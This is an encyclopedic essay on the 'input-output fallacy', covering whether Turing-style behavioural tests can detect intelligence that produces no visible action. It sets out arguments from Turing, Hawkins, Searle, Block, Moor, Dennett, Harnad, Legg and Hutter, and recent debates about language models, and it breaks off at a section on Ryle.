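# The input-output fallacy: can behavioural tests capture intelligence that produces no visible action?

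## Turing's test and the charge that it looks only at outputs

The input-output fallacy is the supposed mistake of treating intelligence as nothing more than a way of getting from inputs to outputs. Critics accuse behavioural tests of this mistake, especially the test that the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, because such tests judge a system only by its outputs in response to chosen inputs. They argue that a person can sit still and think, so a test that records only what a system does will miss some of the thinking it is meant to detect. The dispute involves both what intelligence is and how an observer could find out whether something has it, and these two questions are easy to confuse.

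### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by how people use the words would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a game.

The first form of Turing's game is played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, may question both, and must say at the end which is which. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer and may lie. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same. All three type, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who is who.

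Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The machine therefore doesn't need to fool everybody, only to do about as well as the man did. Further on in the paper, Turing restates the game with a computer as A and a man as B. Later accounts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, simplify it to one person, one machine and an interrogator who must tell them apart.

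The inputs in this game are the interrogator's typed questions, and the outputs are the typed replies. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (which the witness declines to write), an addition and a move in a chess endgame, and he thought the method suited almost any field of human endeavour. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the witness, and cannot demand a demonstration if the witness boasts of strength or courage. Turing wanted these limits because he meant to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and he saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

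The interrogator in Turing's test can also use the timing of replies. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later says that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The interrogator can judge the witness by the answer and the delay, but not by what happened inside the witness during the pause.

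Turing also made a forecast that people often mistake for the pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In 2014 some people claimed that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed the test because it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was very small, and that the length of the conversation and the percentage belong to the forecast; anyone who runs the test can set them higher.

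### What Turing conceded

Soon after setting out the rules of his game, Turing raised an objection to it. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he set it aside in a single sentence, saying that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

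This is less evasive than it looks, because Turing wanted to know whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the test. A single machine that did well would answer that question, even if many others thought in some foreign way and did badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point in reply to the complaint that the test is chauvinistic. On its reading, Turing claims that success in conversation gives good grounds for crediting a thing with intelligence like ours, not that only things which succeed have intelligence. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine, however well it could think.

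Turing's concession, however, covers only a machine that answers in ways no human would. He does not consider a thinker that gives no answer at all, which is the case his later critic starts from.

### An input-output mapping

Critics say that Turing's followers confuse intelligence with an input-output mapping, the rule that pairs each possible history of inputs with the output the system gives. Turing's own paper contains a good small example of such a mapping, which he uses to explain what a digital computer is.

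An imaginary wheel has three positions. Once a second it clicks round to the next position, unless somebody holds it still with a lever. A lamp is on only when the wheel is in position 3. The lever is the input and the lamp is the output. If the wheel starts in position 1, the first few entries are as follows.

| Lever, second by second | Position of the wheel | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | off |
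| free | 2 | off |
| held | 1 | off |
| free, free | 3 | on |
| free, held | 2 | off |
| free, free, free | 1 | off |

The mapping consists of the left-hand and right-hand columns. The lamp is on exactly when the number of seconds in which the lever was free leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three. This rule does not use the middle column, which gives the position of the wheel.

The lamp is off in positions 1 and 2, so an observer cannot tell them apart at a single glance. If the wheel runs, the lamp comes on after one second if the wheel was in position 2 and after two seconds if it was in position 1. A second machine could have six positions instead of three, start in position 1, and light its lamp in positions 3 and 6. It would obey the same rule about remainders and so have the same mapping, so operating the lever could not show which of the two machines controls the lamp.

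Turing knew well that different machines can behave identically, and he relied on this. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps. If the two machines played the imitation game against each other, the interrogator could not tell them apart.

For a machine that converses, the history is everything the interrogator has typed so far and the output is the next reply. If the machine contains a random element, the mapping gives each reply a probability. The number of possible histories is enormous, and any actual conversation includes only one sequence of them, so a test can only sample the mapping.

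### Hawkins in the dark

Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and in 2002 founded a research institute for the theory of the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins and Blakeslee trace the failures of artificial intelligence to a belief the field took from Turing, that a system's inner workings do not matter so long as it produces humanlike behaviour. Hawkins makes the same criticism of the neural networks of the 1980s, which learned to map input patterns to output patterns and whose builders cared mainly about whether the output was correct.

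Hawkins gives ordinary examples of understanding without visible behaviour. When he reads a story quietly, he writes, he does nothing that anyone could see, yet his understanding is clear, at least to him. Someone watching could not tell whether he follows the story, or even whether he knows the language. They might question him afterwards, but the understanding took place while he was reading and not only when he answered. A chapter later, he writes that one can be intelligent "just lying in the dark, thinking and understanding." He also recalls a day in April 1986 when he looked round his office at the chairs, posters and plants and noticed that he understood what he saw without doing anything about it. Hawkins and Blakeslee conclude that behaviour is a manifestation of intelligence but not a necessary part of it.

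Hawkins follows these cases of thinking without behaviour with an example of the reverse, borrowed from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980, Searle described a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers messages in it by following an English rulebook for handling the characters. His answers are so good that a Chinese reader outside believes someone who understands Chinese must have written them. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Others replied that the room as a whole does, or that the man does without knowing it. Hawkins and Blakeslee side with Searle because Hawkins could not see understanding happening anywhere in the setup, but the book offers little support for this view beyond that intuition.

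Hawkins accepts that machines could think. He considers himself a functionalist, someone who holds that a mind depends on how its parts are organised rather than what they are made of. He grants that a computer simulating a whole brain would be as intelligent as the brain, but he criticises people who look for intelligence in the output and so never ask how the parts are organised.

Hawkins's own answer is that intelligence is prediction from memory. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, stores sequences of patterns, keeping the relations and dropping the detail, which is why people recognise a tune in any key. Given part of a pattern, it recalls the rest and uses it to predict what the senses will detect next. If somebody moved the knob on your front door by an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it. Hawkins and Blakeslee think the only explanation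 is that your brain had already predicted, without your being aware of it, where the knob would be and how it would feel. On this view, understanding consists of predictions that come true, and a failed prediction leaves you confused and makes you pay attention. Hawkins grants that an animal's survival ultimately depends on behaviour, but he thinks that complex behaviour evolved first and that the cortex began as a memory which helped animals use the behaviour they already had. He therefore concludes, against Turing, that "Prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence." He adds that a Chinese Room with this kind of memory, able to predict the next characters and the next turn of the story, really would understand.

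The door example is decent evidence that brains form expectations. The claim that intelligence consists in forming them goes much further, and the criticism of Turing does not depend on it. Someone could agree that thinking goes on unseen inside the head and hold any theory about what it is. The criticism also does not depend on the book's account of how badly AI was doing. In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote that no computer understood language as well as a three-year-old. *Book Review*, a later review on the website GreaterWrong, estimates that by 2020 machines could do more than half of the things on the book's list of failures, using methods no closer to how the brain works. This counts against Hawkins's forecasts but not against the example of the man lying in the dark.

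### Where the phrase comes from

Hawkins and Blakeslee use the phrase "input-output fallacy" at least twice, in two rather different senses. First, they apply it to neuroscientists who present a fixed input, look at the output, and draw the brain as a one-way flowchart from the senses to the muscles. They object that this method leaves out time and the very large number of connections that run backwards, towards the senses. The second sense, which is the one that bears on Turing, is the assumption that intelligence lies in the behaviour a system produces, which Hawkins considers the central failing of AI and neural network research. Neither is quite a fallacy in the logician's sense of a bad inference, because Hawkins is objecting to an assumption that he takes to be false.

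The idea appeared before the book, in *That's Not How My Brain Works* (Mann, 1999), an interview with Hawkins for *Technology Review*. The interview already includes the displaced doorknob and the remark that people wrongly view the brain as "a sort of input-output box". Hawkins told Mann that intelligence is an internal measure of how well an organism predicts its input, not an external measure of behaviour. It is unclear who first spoke of an input-output "fallacy", and the phrase has not become a standard term.

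Critics still make this complaint under other names. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that AI companies that advertise high scores on behavioural tests are still following Turing's approach. He thinks there are hard limits on what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should try to uncover the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing, arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent.

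### The argument step by step

Hawkins never sets his case out as premises and conclusion. Assembled from the silent reader, the dark room and the Chinese Room, it comes to something like this:

1. A behavioural test observes only inputs and outputs.
2. Thought can occur without affecting outputs.
3. Systems with the same outputs can differ in whether they think.
4. So intelligence is not an input-output mapping.
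5. So behavioural tests cannot capture intelligence.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and Turing designed his game to satisfy it. Premise 2 rests on the examples of the silent reader and the man in the dark. It can be interpreted in more than one way, since the reader's understanding affects nothing while she reads but would affect her answers if somebody questioned her. Premise 3 rests on the Chinese Room, though philosophers more often defend it with Ned Block's lookup-table machine, an imagined device that finds a stored reply to every possible conversation so far. The two wheels support part of premise 3, because they have the same mapping and different insides, but they do not show that a difference in the insides can be the difference between thinking and not thinking. Showing that requires a case like Searle's or Block's.

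Step 4 is a claim about what intelligence is, or at least what it is not, while step 5 is about what an observer can find out. In the example of the three-position wheel, the wheel's position is not the same thing as the lamp's state, but anyone who knows how the machine works can discover the position by watching the lamp for a couple of seconds. An observer who does not know whether the wheel has three positions or six can never find out from the lamp. Getting from step 4 to step 5 therefore requires a further premise about how well outputs indicate what goes on inside in the cases that concern us, and the numbered argument does not contain one.

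Hawkins and Blakeslee assert both conclusions without marking the step between them. In the prologue, they say the great mistake is to believe that behaviour defines intelligence, which concerns step 4. In the first chapter, their thesis is that "understanding cannot be measured by external behavior", which is step 5. They seem to contradict this in the same passage when they write that we can judge whether a computer is intelligent only by its output. Hawkins may mean this as a description of the trouble AI is in, but he does not explain.

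Turing declined to define thinking. He called the game a "criterion" and thought the original question too meaningless to discuss. Hawkins and Blakeslee nevertheless report him as holding that a computer which fools the interrogator is intelligent "by definition". Someone who offers a criterion can readily accept step 4 but has to resist step 5. Turing did so chiefly by pointing out that we have no better evidence for the thoughts of other people.

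Premises 2 and 3 also imply different errors. If thought can occur without affecting outputs, a test may give a false negative, missing an ability the system has, as when an onlooker decides that the silent reader does not know the language. If systems with the same outputs can differ in whether they think, a test may give a false positive, indicating an ability the system lacks, because one of them may pass with replies produced without thinking. The Chinese Room is an example of a false positive if Searle is right about it.

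Turing accepted from the start that his test could give false negatives, since a machine might think in its own way and lose the game. He made no similar allowance for false positives. He supposed that by an "easy contrivance" his opponents meant something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, and he did not believe they would still use that phrase for a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning.

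## The case for judging intelligence by what a system does

Anyone who defends Turing's test has to explain how passing it relates to being intelligent. The boldest answer is that being intelligent is nothing more than being able to pass. A more cautious defender treats a pass as evidence of intelligence, which a system could have without passing. Turing, replying to a critic, argued that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has for any mind except their own. The argument drawn from Hawkins concludes that intelligence is not an input-output mapping (step 4) and that behavioural tests cannot capture it (step 5). A defender who accepts the first conclusion can still keep the test by rejecting the second.

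### Passing as the definition

Operationalism is the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure scientists use to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927, arguing, for example, that once you have said how to measure a length, there is nothing left to say about what length is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) considers an operationalist reading of Turing's proposal, in which "intelligent" simply means "would pass the Turing test if somebody administered it".

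Defining intelligence by behaviour lets two people who disagree about a machine settle the matter by running a test, and neither can demand some further, invisible property after seeing the result. The drawback, as Block points out, is that the test becomes infallible by definition, so nobody can ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent.

Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that at least one person has failed a Turing test, because they knew so much about Shakespeare that a judge decided the answers must have come from a machine. An operationalist, who defines intelligence by the test result, would have to conclude that this person was not intelligent. Most people would conclude that the judge made a mistake, which means they treat intelligence as something other than the judge's verdict.

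Step 4 is a direct objection to this version if premise 2 or premise 3 is true. The operationalist can reject premise 3, because if "intelligent" means "would pass", two machines that would both pass must both be intelligent. But philosophers have argued about Searle's Chinese Room for more than forty years, and neither side seems to be contradicting itself. Insisting on the definition changes the subject of that dispute without settling it.

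Turing probably did not hold this view. His biographer Andrew Hodges calls the game an operational definition of thinking, but Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, gives several reasons against this reading. The game's result depends on the interrogator's reaction, and a gullible interrogator may be fooled. Someone who equated thinking with behaviour would do better to set the machine a series of tasks, with no deception and no human rival. Turing also declined to define thinking. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that if he had to define it, he could probably say only "that it was a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

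A philosopher can, however, identify intelligence with inputs and outputs without claiming that any test for it is infallible. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends such a view of beliefs, desires and intelligence, though not of conscious experience. He means the inputs and outputs of the brain, not the body. Signals arrive at the brain's sensory neurons and leave from its motor neurons. On his view, two brains have the same beliefs and the same intelligence if the states of their motor neurons depend in the same way on the states of their sensory neurons, however different the wiring in between, and an interrogator might still misjudge either brain.

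Pelczar offers two arguments. The first starts from the platitude that our beliefs and desires are whatever is mainly responsible for the behaviour we take as a sign of them. The input-output properties of our brains are mainly responsible for that behaviour, so he concludes that our beliefs and desires are those properties. The second argument is that natural selection favours a brain chiefly for what it disposes the animal to do, and the internal wiring matters to selection mostly through its effect on the brain's outputs. If brains evolved to think, then thinking consists in having the right input-output properties.

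Neither argument quite shows that thinking is identical to a pattern of behaviour. Natural selection favoured hearts because they move blood, but a heartbeat is a contraction of muscle, and a pump of another design could move blood without one. Similarly, "thinking" could name the process inside the brain rather than the pattern of behaviour that made the process useful. Pelczar concedes that his opponents can say this, and asks them to show that some particular feature of the wiring is necessary for thought. That is a fair demand, and he accepts the consequence that even a lookup-table machine with the right input-output properties would think. But until somebody settles what thought requires, his arguments cast doubt on step 4 without refuting it.

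### Passing as evidence

A test can be good without being the thing it measures. People can tell how warm a room is from a thermometer because, in normal conditions, the reading depends on the temperature. The reading can still be wrong if the thermometer sticks or somebody holds a match to the bulb, and the room keeps its temperature if the glass breaks.

The American philosopher James Moor argued in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) that we believe other people think because this belief is part of a theory that explains what they do by postulating information processes inside them. He saw no reason why we could not come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. On this account, thinking is internal, and a machine that passes a rigorous test gives us good inductive grounds for believing that it thinks. In a 2001 paper, Moor explicitly defended the test as an inductive one and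 rejected the operational reading.

Moor can accept Hawkins's argument through step 4. To reach step 5, the critic needs a further premise about how poorly outputs indicate thought, and a made-up example shows how strong that premise would have to be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 machines can think, and that a thinking machine passes the test 80 per cent of the time and an unthinking one 5 per cent of the time. Then 80 thinking machines and 45 unthinking ones pass, so a machine that passes has a 64 per cent chance of being a thinker, up from 10 per cent before the test. Passing a second, independent test raises the chance to about 97 per cent. A machine that fails the first test has about a 2 per cent chance of being a thinker.

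Suppose that none of these machines has any way of replying. They all fail, so a machine that has failed still has a 10 per cent chance of being a thinker. The test result is uninformative because a machine would fail whether or not it was a thinker. Step 5 would follow if the result were also uninformative for machines that can reply, but nothing in the example of the man lying in the dark suggests that it is.

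The calculation depends on the two tests being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that long sessions, skilled participants and many repetitions can make the chance of a lucky pass as small as one likes. These measures do not rule out a reliable method of producing good answers without thought, since a method that worked in the first test would work again in the second.

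Moor accepts that evidence from inside the machine can overturn a verdict based on conversation. If it turned out that a person had been running the machine by remote control, he says, we would have to reassess our verdict, even though no interrogator could have seen the operator. His defence therefore does not depend on looking only at outputs.

Proudfoot objects that Turing cannot have meant the test to be inductive, as Moor claims. In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed "to go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing agreed. This counts against Moor's reading of Turing, but the merit of an inductive test doesn't depend on whether Turing thought of it.

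### How much a conversation can cover

Moor's defence depends on how hard the test is to pass without thinking. In "Can Machines Think?" (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is very hard. He attributed to Turing what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

Dennett compared the Turing test with a quick test for whether a city is great, which checks whether a visitor on a random day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. These things don't make a city great, and a small town determined to pass could hire the players and a cook and rent a cheap Rembrandt. But a place that has them without trying to pass the test will almost certainly have thousands of other things that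 nobody checked.

A conversation is a good test of intelligence if the interrogator may raise any subject and follow up any answer, because the machine's builder does not know beforehand which questions are coming. A question about one word in a poem can require knowledge of metre, the seasons and what people find flattering. Restricting the conversation to one topic lets the builder prepare for it. Legg and Hutter criticise the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, for this kind of restriction. They found that when the organisers restricted the conversation, the most successful entrants concentrated even more on faking human failings.

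Dennett's argument assumes that no single trick works for every subject. The lookup-table machine would be such a trick if anyone could build one, and some critics of language models suspect that training on an enormous amount of human writing has produced another. The argument also defends the test only against false positives. It gives a reason to trust a pass, but it does not help with someone who says nothing, because an interrogator cannot probe them.

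### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, said in a 1949 lecture that he would agree that "machine equals brain" only if a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it. This is close to premise 3 in Hawkins's argument. Jefferson could credit one machine with a mind and deny that another had one, even if both printed the same sonnet.

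Turing replied that, taken strictly, Jefferson's objection meant that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and that the only way to know a man thinks is to be that man. Turing allowed that this might be the most logical view, but said it makes communicating ideas difficult. People adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks instead of continually arguing about it. Turing expected that Jefferson would rather accept the imitation game as a test than doubt that other people have minds.

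Turing then asked what Jefferson would make of a machine that could discuss its sonnet. He imagined an oral examination in which the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. An examiner would take such answers from a student as a sign that the student understood the poem and had not merely memorised it.

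Turing disputes step 5 but not step 4. He shows that step 5 would prove too much, because if outputs could never reveal thought, nobody could find out that other people think. This is effective against Hawkins and Blakeslee's thesis that external behaviour cannot measure understanding, because they too presumably judge whether other people have understood by what those people say and do.

Turing's reply is less effective as an argument that a machine and a person who give the same answers deserve the same verdict. That would follow if behaviour were our only reason for thinking that other people have minds, but it may not be. You know from your own case that thought goes with a human brain and a human upbringing, and other people have those as well as the ability to converse. Harnad (2001) writes in *Minds, Machines and Turing* that doubts about whether your neighbour has a mind are only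 a philosopher's doubts, but that they turn into real uncertainty somewhere along the way from other mammals to invertebrates, plants and artefacts. Turing's reply establishes that behaviour has to count for something when we judge a machine, but how much it should count compared with the same behaviour in a person remains open.

### Harnad's robot

Harnad nevertheless thinks the principle behind Turing's test is right, whatever Turing intended by it. He calls it "an epistemic point, not an ontic one", meaning that it concerns what we can know about a candidate, not what the candidate is. If we cannot tell two candidates apart by anything they do, it would be arbitrary to say that one has a mind and the other does not.

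Harnad objects that Turing's version of the test leaves out most of what people do. He calls it T2, the pen-pal test, because only words go in and come out. He also insists that a single evening proves little. To pass, a system must be able to correspond with many different people for a lifetime without any of them being able to tell it from a real pen-pal.

Harnad does not think even T2, the pen-pal test, is enough. If you enclosed a photograph with a letter and asked your pen-pal what he thought of the blue object in it, a computer without sensors could not answer. Harnad therefore proposes T3, a robotic test, in which the candidate must also recognise, handle and move among things as a person can. T3 includes everything in T2, and he believes a machine could not master talk about the world without some of these other abilities, because words get their meaning in part from our dealings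 with the things they stand for.

Harnad's further reason comes from the Chinese Room. If a program is enough for understanding, no matter what runs it, Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. He cannot do the same with a robot's sensors and limbs, because they are physical parts, not steps in a program. Harnad concludes that Searle's example counts against a purely computational candidate in T2 but not against T3. He admits that some understanding other than Searle's might arise in the process, as Searle's critics reply, but he finds this hard to believe.

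A critic like Hawkins will also want to look inside the robot. In Harnad's T4, the candidate's internal functions must match ours too, and in T5 it must be physically the same in every respect that science can detect. He argues against requiring either by asking you to imagine learning today that nine friends you have known for forty years are all artificial. Three match people only in what they can do, three also match in their internal functions, and three are made of real biological molecules. Harnad asks which of them you could now safely deprive of their civil rights, and expects you to answer "none."

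This argument is persuasive about how to treat the nine friends, but it is weaker evidence that they all have minds, because someone who was merely unsure would also refuse to take their rights away. Harnad does not claim certainty, since he holds that no test can prove a candidate has a mind.

Harnad's demand that a test cover more than words has gained force now that programs write fluently. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, observes that ChatGPT can produce a sonnet on demand and argues that such fluency still leaves out something profound about intelligence. But T3 widens the range of outputs that a tester looks at, so it helps Moor's defence more than it helps with the man in the dark, because those outputs still don't reveal a thought that a candidate never acts on.

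### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter want to measure intelligence without human judges or conversation. They object that a machine can do better on Turing's test by faking typing errors and bad arithmetic, which makes the test one of humanness, and that the results depend on who the judges are. Their alternative, universal intelligence, is a formula that assigns a score to anything that acts, though no program can calculate that score exactly.

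An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Legg and Hutter define the agent as a function, written π, which gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The agent in their mathematics is therefore an input-output mapping and nothing else. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, up to a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

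Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this rule will guess right more often in simple environments, and they think a test of intelligence should reward it for following the rule.

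A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. Suppose the shortest programs for them are one, two and three bits long (real ones would be far longer), and the maximum reward in each is 1. In the first, the agent gets a reward by pressing a lever, and in the second by pressing two levers in turn. In the third, it must move while music plays and keep still when the music stops, so an agent that never moves gets half the reward.

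| Environment | K | Weight | A capable agent earns | Doing nothing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two levers in turn | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Musical game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The capable agent scores 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.7875. An agent that works out the perfect strategy for all three games but never acts on it earns nothing from the levers and half the reward in the musical game. Its score is 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625, the same as a rock would get.

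Legg and Hutter apply their definition only to things that are capable of output, so one should perhaps imagine the rock wired to a motor that never runs. The silent planner still gives the same response to every history as the rock does, whatever it works out. Two things with the same responses are the same function π, so the definition cannot represent the planner and the rock as different agents, let alone score them differently.

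This is the plainest form of step 4. If the planner is intelligent and the rock is not, then universal intelligence is not the same thing as intelligence. The planner would probably not trouble Legg and Hutter much, since they criticise another test for being too passive: "Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator!" They measure how well an agent achieves goals, and a planner that never acts achieves very little.

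Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their definition places no restrictions on an agent's inner workings. They discuss Block and Searle's objection to Turing's test, that a machine might answer from a gigantic table without any real intelligence. They reply that the same objection can be made against any test that considers only external behaviour, "that is, most intelligence tests". By their reasoning, someone who rejects their measure for this reason should be ready to reject ordinary IQ tests as well.

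This reply is weak because IQ tests rely on something we already know about the people who take them, as Legg and Hutter themselves point out a few pages later. They write that using an IQ test means assuming that the person taking it is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. That is true of people but may be false of a computer, which could get a respectable score and be useless at everything else. Their own measure guards against such a machine by testing it in an endless variety of environments, where a few special tricks would add little to its score. Dennett gives the same answer, but it does not help with a machine that performs well everywhere without thinking, if such a machine is possible, or with one that thinks but never acts.

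Nobody can run the full test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest a computable substitute, and a practical version would use a large sample of environments. The score would then be an estimate, so Moor's question about how far to trust it applies again.

### The claim that machines have already done it

In the February 2026 *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist answer that it does, citing behavioural evidence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues add that readers have preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts, and that models have achieved gold-medal scores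 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians to prove theorems and suggested hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, it arranges such evidence in tiers, from passing a Turing test through expert performance to superhuman achievement, and treats the first two as already met. The comment repeats Moor's defence with far more evidence than Moor had. It also borrows from Turing's answer to Jefferson, because Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and ask that machines be judged by comparable standards. They object to critics who respond to each new success by predicting failure at the next step, and call this a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

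The 73 per cent result is the weakest evidence on the list. Judges choosing between a person and a perfect copy of a person should pick each about half the time. A machine they pick much more often than the person must be doing something they wrongly associate with being human, so the result depends on the judges as well as the machine. The theorems and confirmed hypotheses are better evidence, because a proof's correctness does not depend on the impression it makes on a reader.

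*Nature* also published replies. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) raises the worry that behavioural tests reward pattern matching, and so credit a system with cognition it lacks. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. We do not fully understand how the mind produces behaviour, and we have no rival explanation when we attribute intelligence to people. Engineers built language models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without any mention of intelligence. On this view, to establish general intelligence in a machine, researchers would have to show that its mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

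It is strange to deny that a system is intelligent because its mechanism explains what it does. No machine could meet that standard, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists could one day explain each remark in terms of neurons, and nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Turing saw this temptation as early as 1952, when, as Proudfoot quotes him, he said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard it "as not being thinking, but a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". Vannacci is right that the known origin of a language model matters to how we weigh its answers, just as Moor would reassess a machine on discovering a hidden operator. But finding the operator shows that somebody else did the thinking, while knowing that a model works by next-token prediction does not rule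 out that the model thinks.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, has a similar reply to people who dismiss a language model as mere prediction. If you ask him what he is doing, he can truthfully answer either "firing neurons" or "writing an essay". He says he is a cognitive scientist, not a behaviourist, and that internal processing exists and matters. He considers it irrelevant only to the judge of a Turing test, who has only the output to go on, as a judge in a cooking competition has only the dish.

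Rapaport adds a distinction between two kinds of judge, who can treat the same output differently. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation, notices nothing wrong and treats the system as intelligent. An incredulous judge is an expert who tests for each item on a list of things that intelligence requires. Rapaport thinks that language models satisfy the credulous judge but not the incredulous one, and he advises people to side with the incredulous judge because the models' answers are not yet trustworthy. He therefore defends Turing's method but rejects the verdict that Chen and colleagues reach with it.

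Rapaport's list of requirements seems to conflict with his defence. He writes that language models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, but without using a reasoning module or a belief-revision module. Both complaints are about the system's internals, which his judge is not supposed to know. Rapaport could answer that lacking these modules affects the output, since he says that a model without one can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth. But then the judge should count the false inferences and ignore the modules. If a later model stopped making such mistakes and still had no reasoning module, Rapaport's own principle would require the judge to pass it.

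## Thought without action: dispositions, capacities and thinkers who never respond

The argument drawn from Hawkins depends on premise 2, that thought can occur without affecting outputs. This premise can be read in three ways. A thought may make no difference to what a person does during a given period, as when she keeps an opinion to herself. It may make no difference to what she would do however she was questioned. Or it may make no difference even to what she would do if she were questioned while healthy and willing to talk. A behaviourist can accept the first claim, but the other two are more damaging.

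### Four silent thinkers

The thinkers in these four examples all have unexpressed thoughts, meaning thoughts that make no difference to what they output while somebody observes them. Hawkins's silent reader understands a story and would talk about it if asked. A patient under curare, a drug that stops nerves from moving muscles, hears a question and thinks of the answer but cannot open her mouth. A prisoner knows the answer and could give it but keeps quiet to protect his friends. The Weather Watchers, creatures invented by the philosopher Galen Strawson, think and feel but have neither the means nor the tendency to act.

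The example of the reader refutes only a behaviourist who equates intelligence with what a system actually does, and who would have to say that people stop being intelligent whenever they sit still. A more careful behaviourist equates intelligence with a behavioural disposition, which is what a system would do if given certain inputs, whether or not it ever gets them. The patient and the prisoner are a problem for that account, because neither would answer if asked. A still more cautious behaviourist can appeal to a behavioural capacity, which is what a system would do given certain inputs and suitable internal conditions, such as the wish to answer and working output organs. The Weather Watchers seem to be the only remaining counterexample to this version.

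| Thinker | Acts intelligently now? | Would, if questioned? | Would, if questioned, able and willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reader | no | yes | yes |
| Patient under curare | no | no | yes |
| Unwilling prisoner | no | no | yes |
| Weather Watcher | no | no | only if somebody rebuilt it |

Hawkins's examples all belong in the top row. The man lying in the dark would presumably answer if you spoke to him. An input-output mapping includes the answers someone would give to questions nobody asked, so a reader who follows the story has a different mapping from one who only moves her eyes over the page. The silent reader therefore doesn't support step 4, the claim that intelligence is not such a mapping, and the critic has to rely on stranger cases.

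### Ryle and the brittle glass

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of the silent reader's kind of understanding in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He opposed the idea that hidden mental events make behaviour intelligent by causing it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* quotes him as inquiring "not into causes" but into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents".

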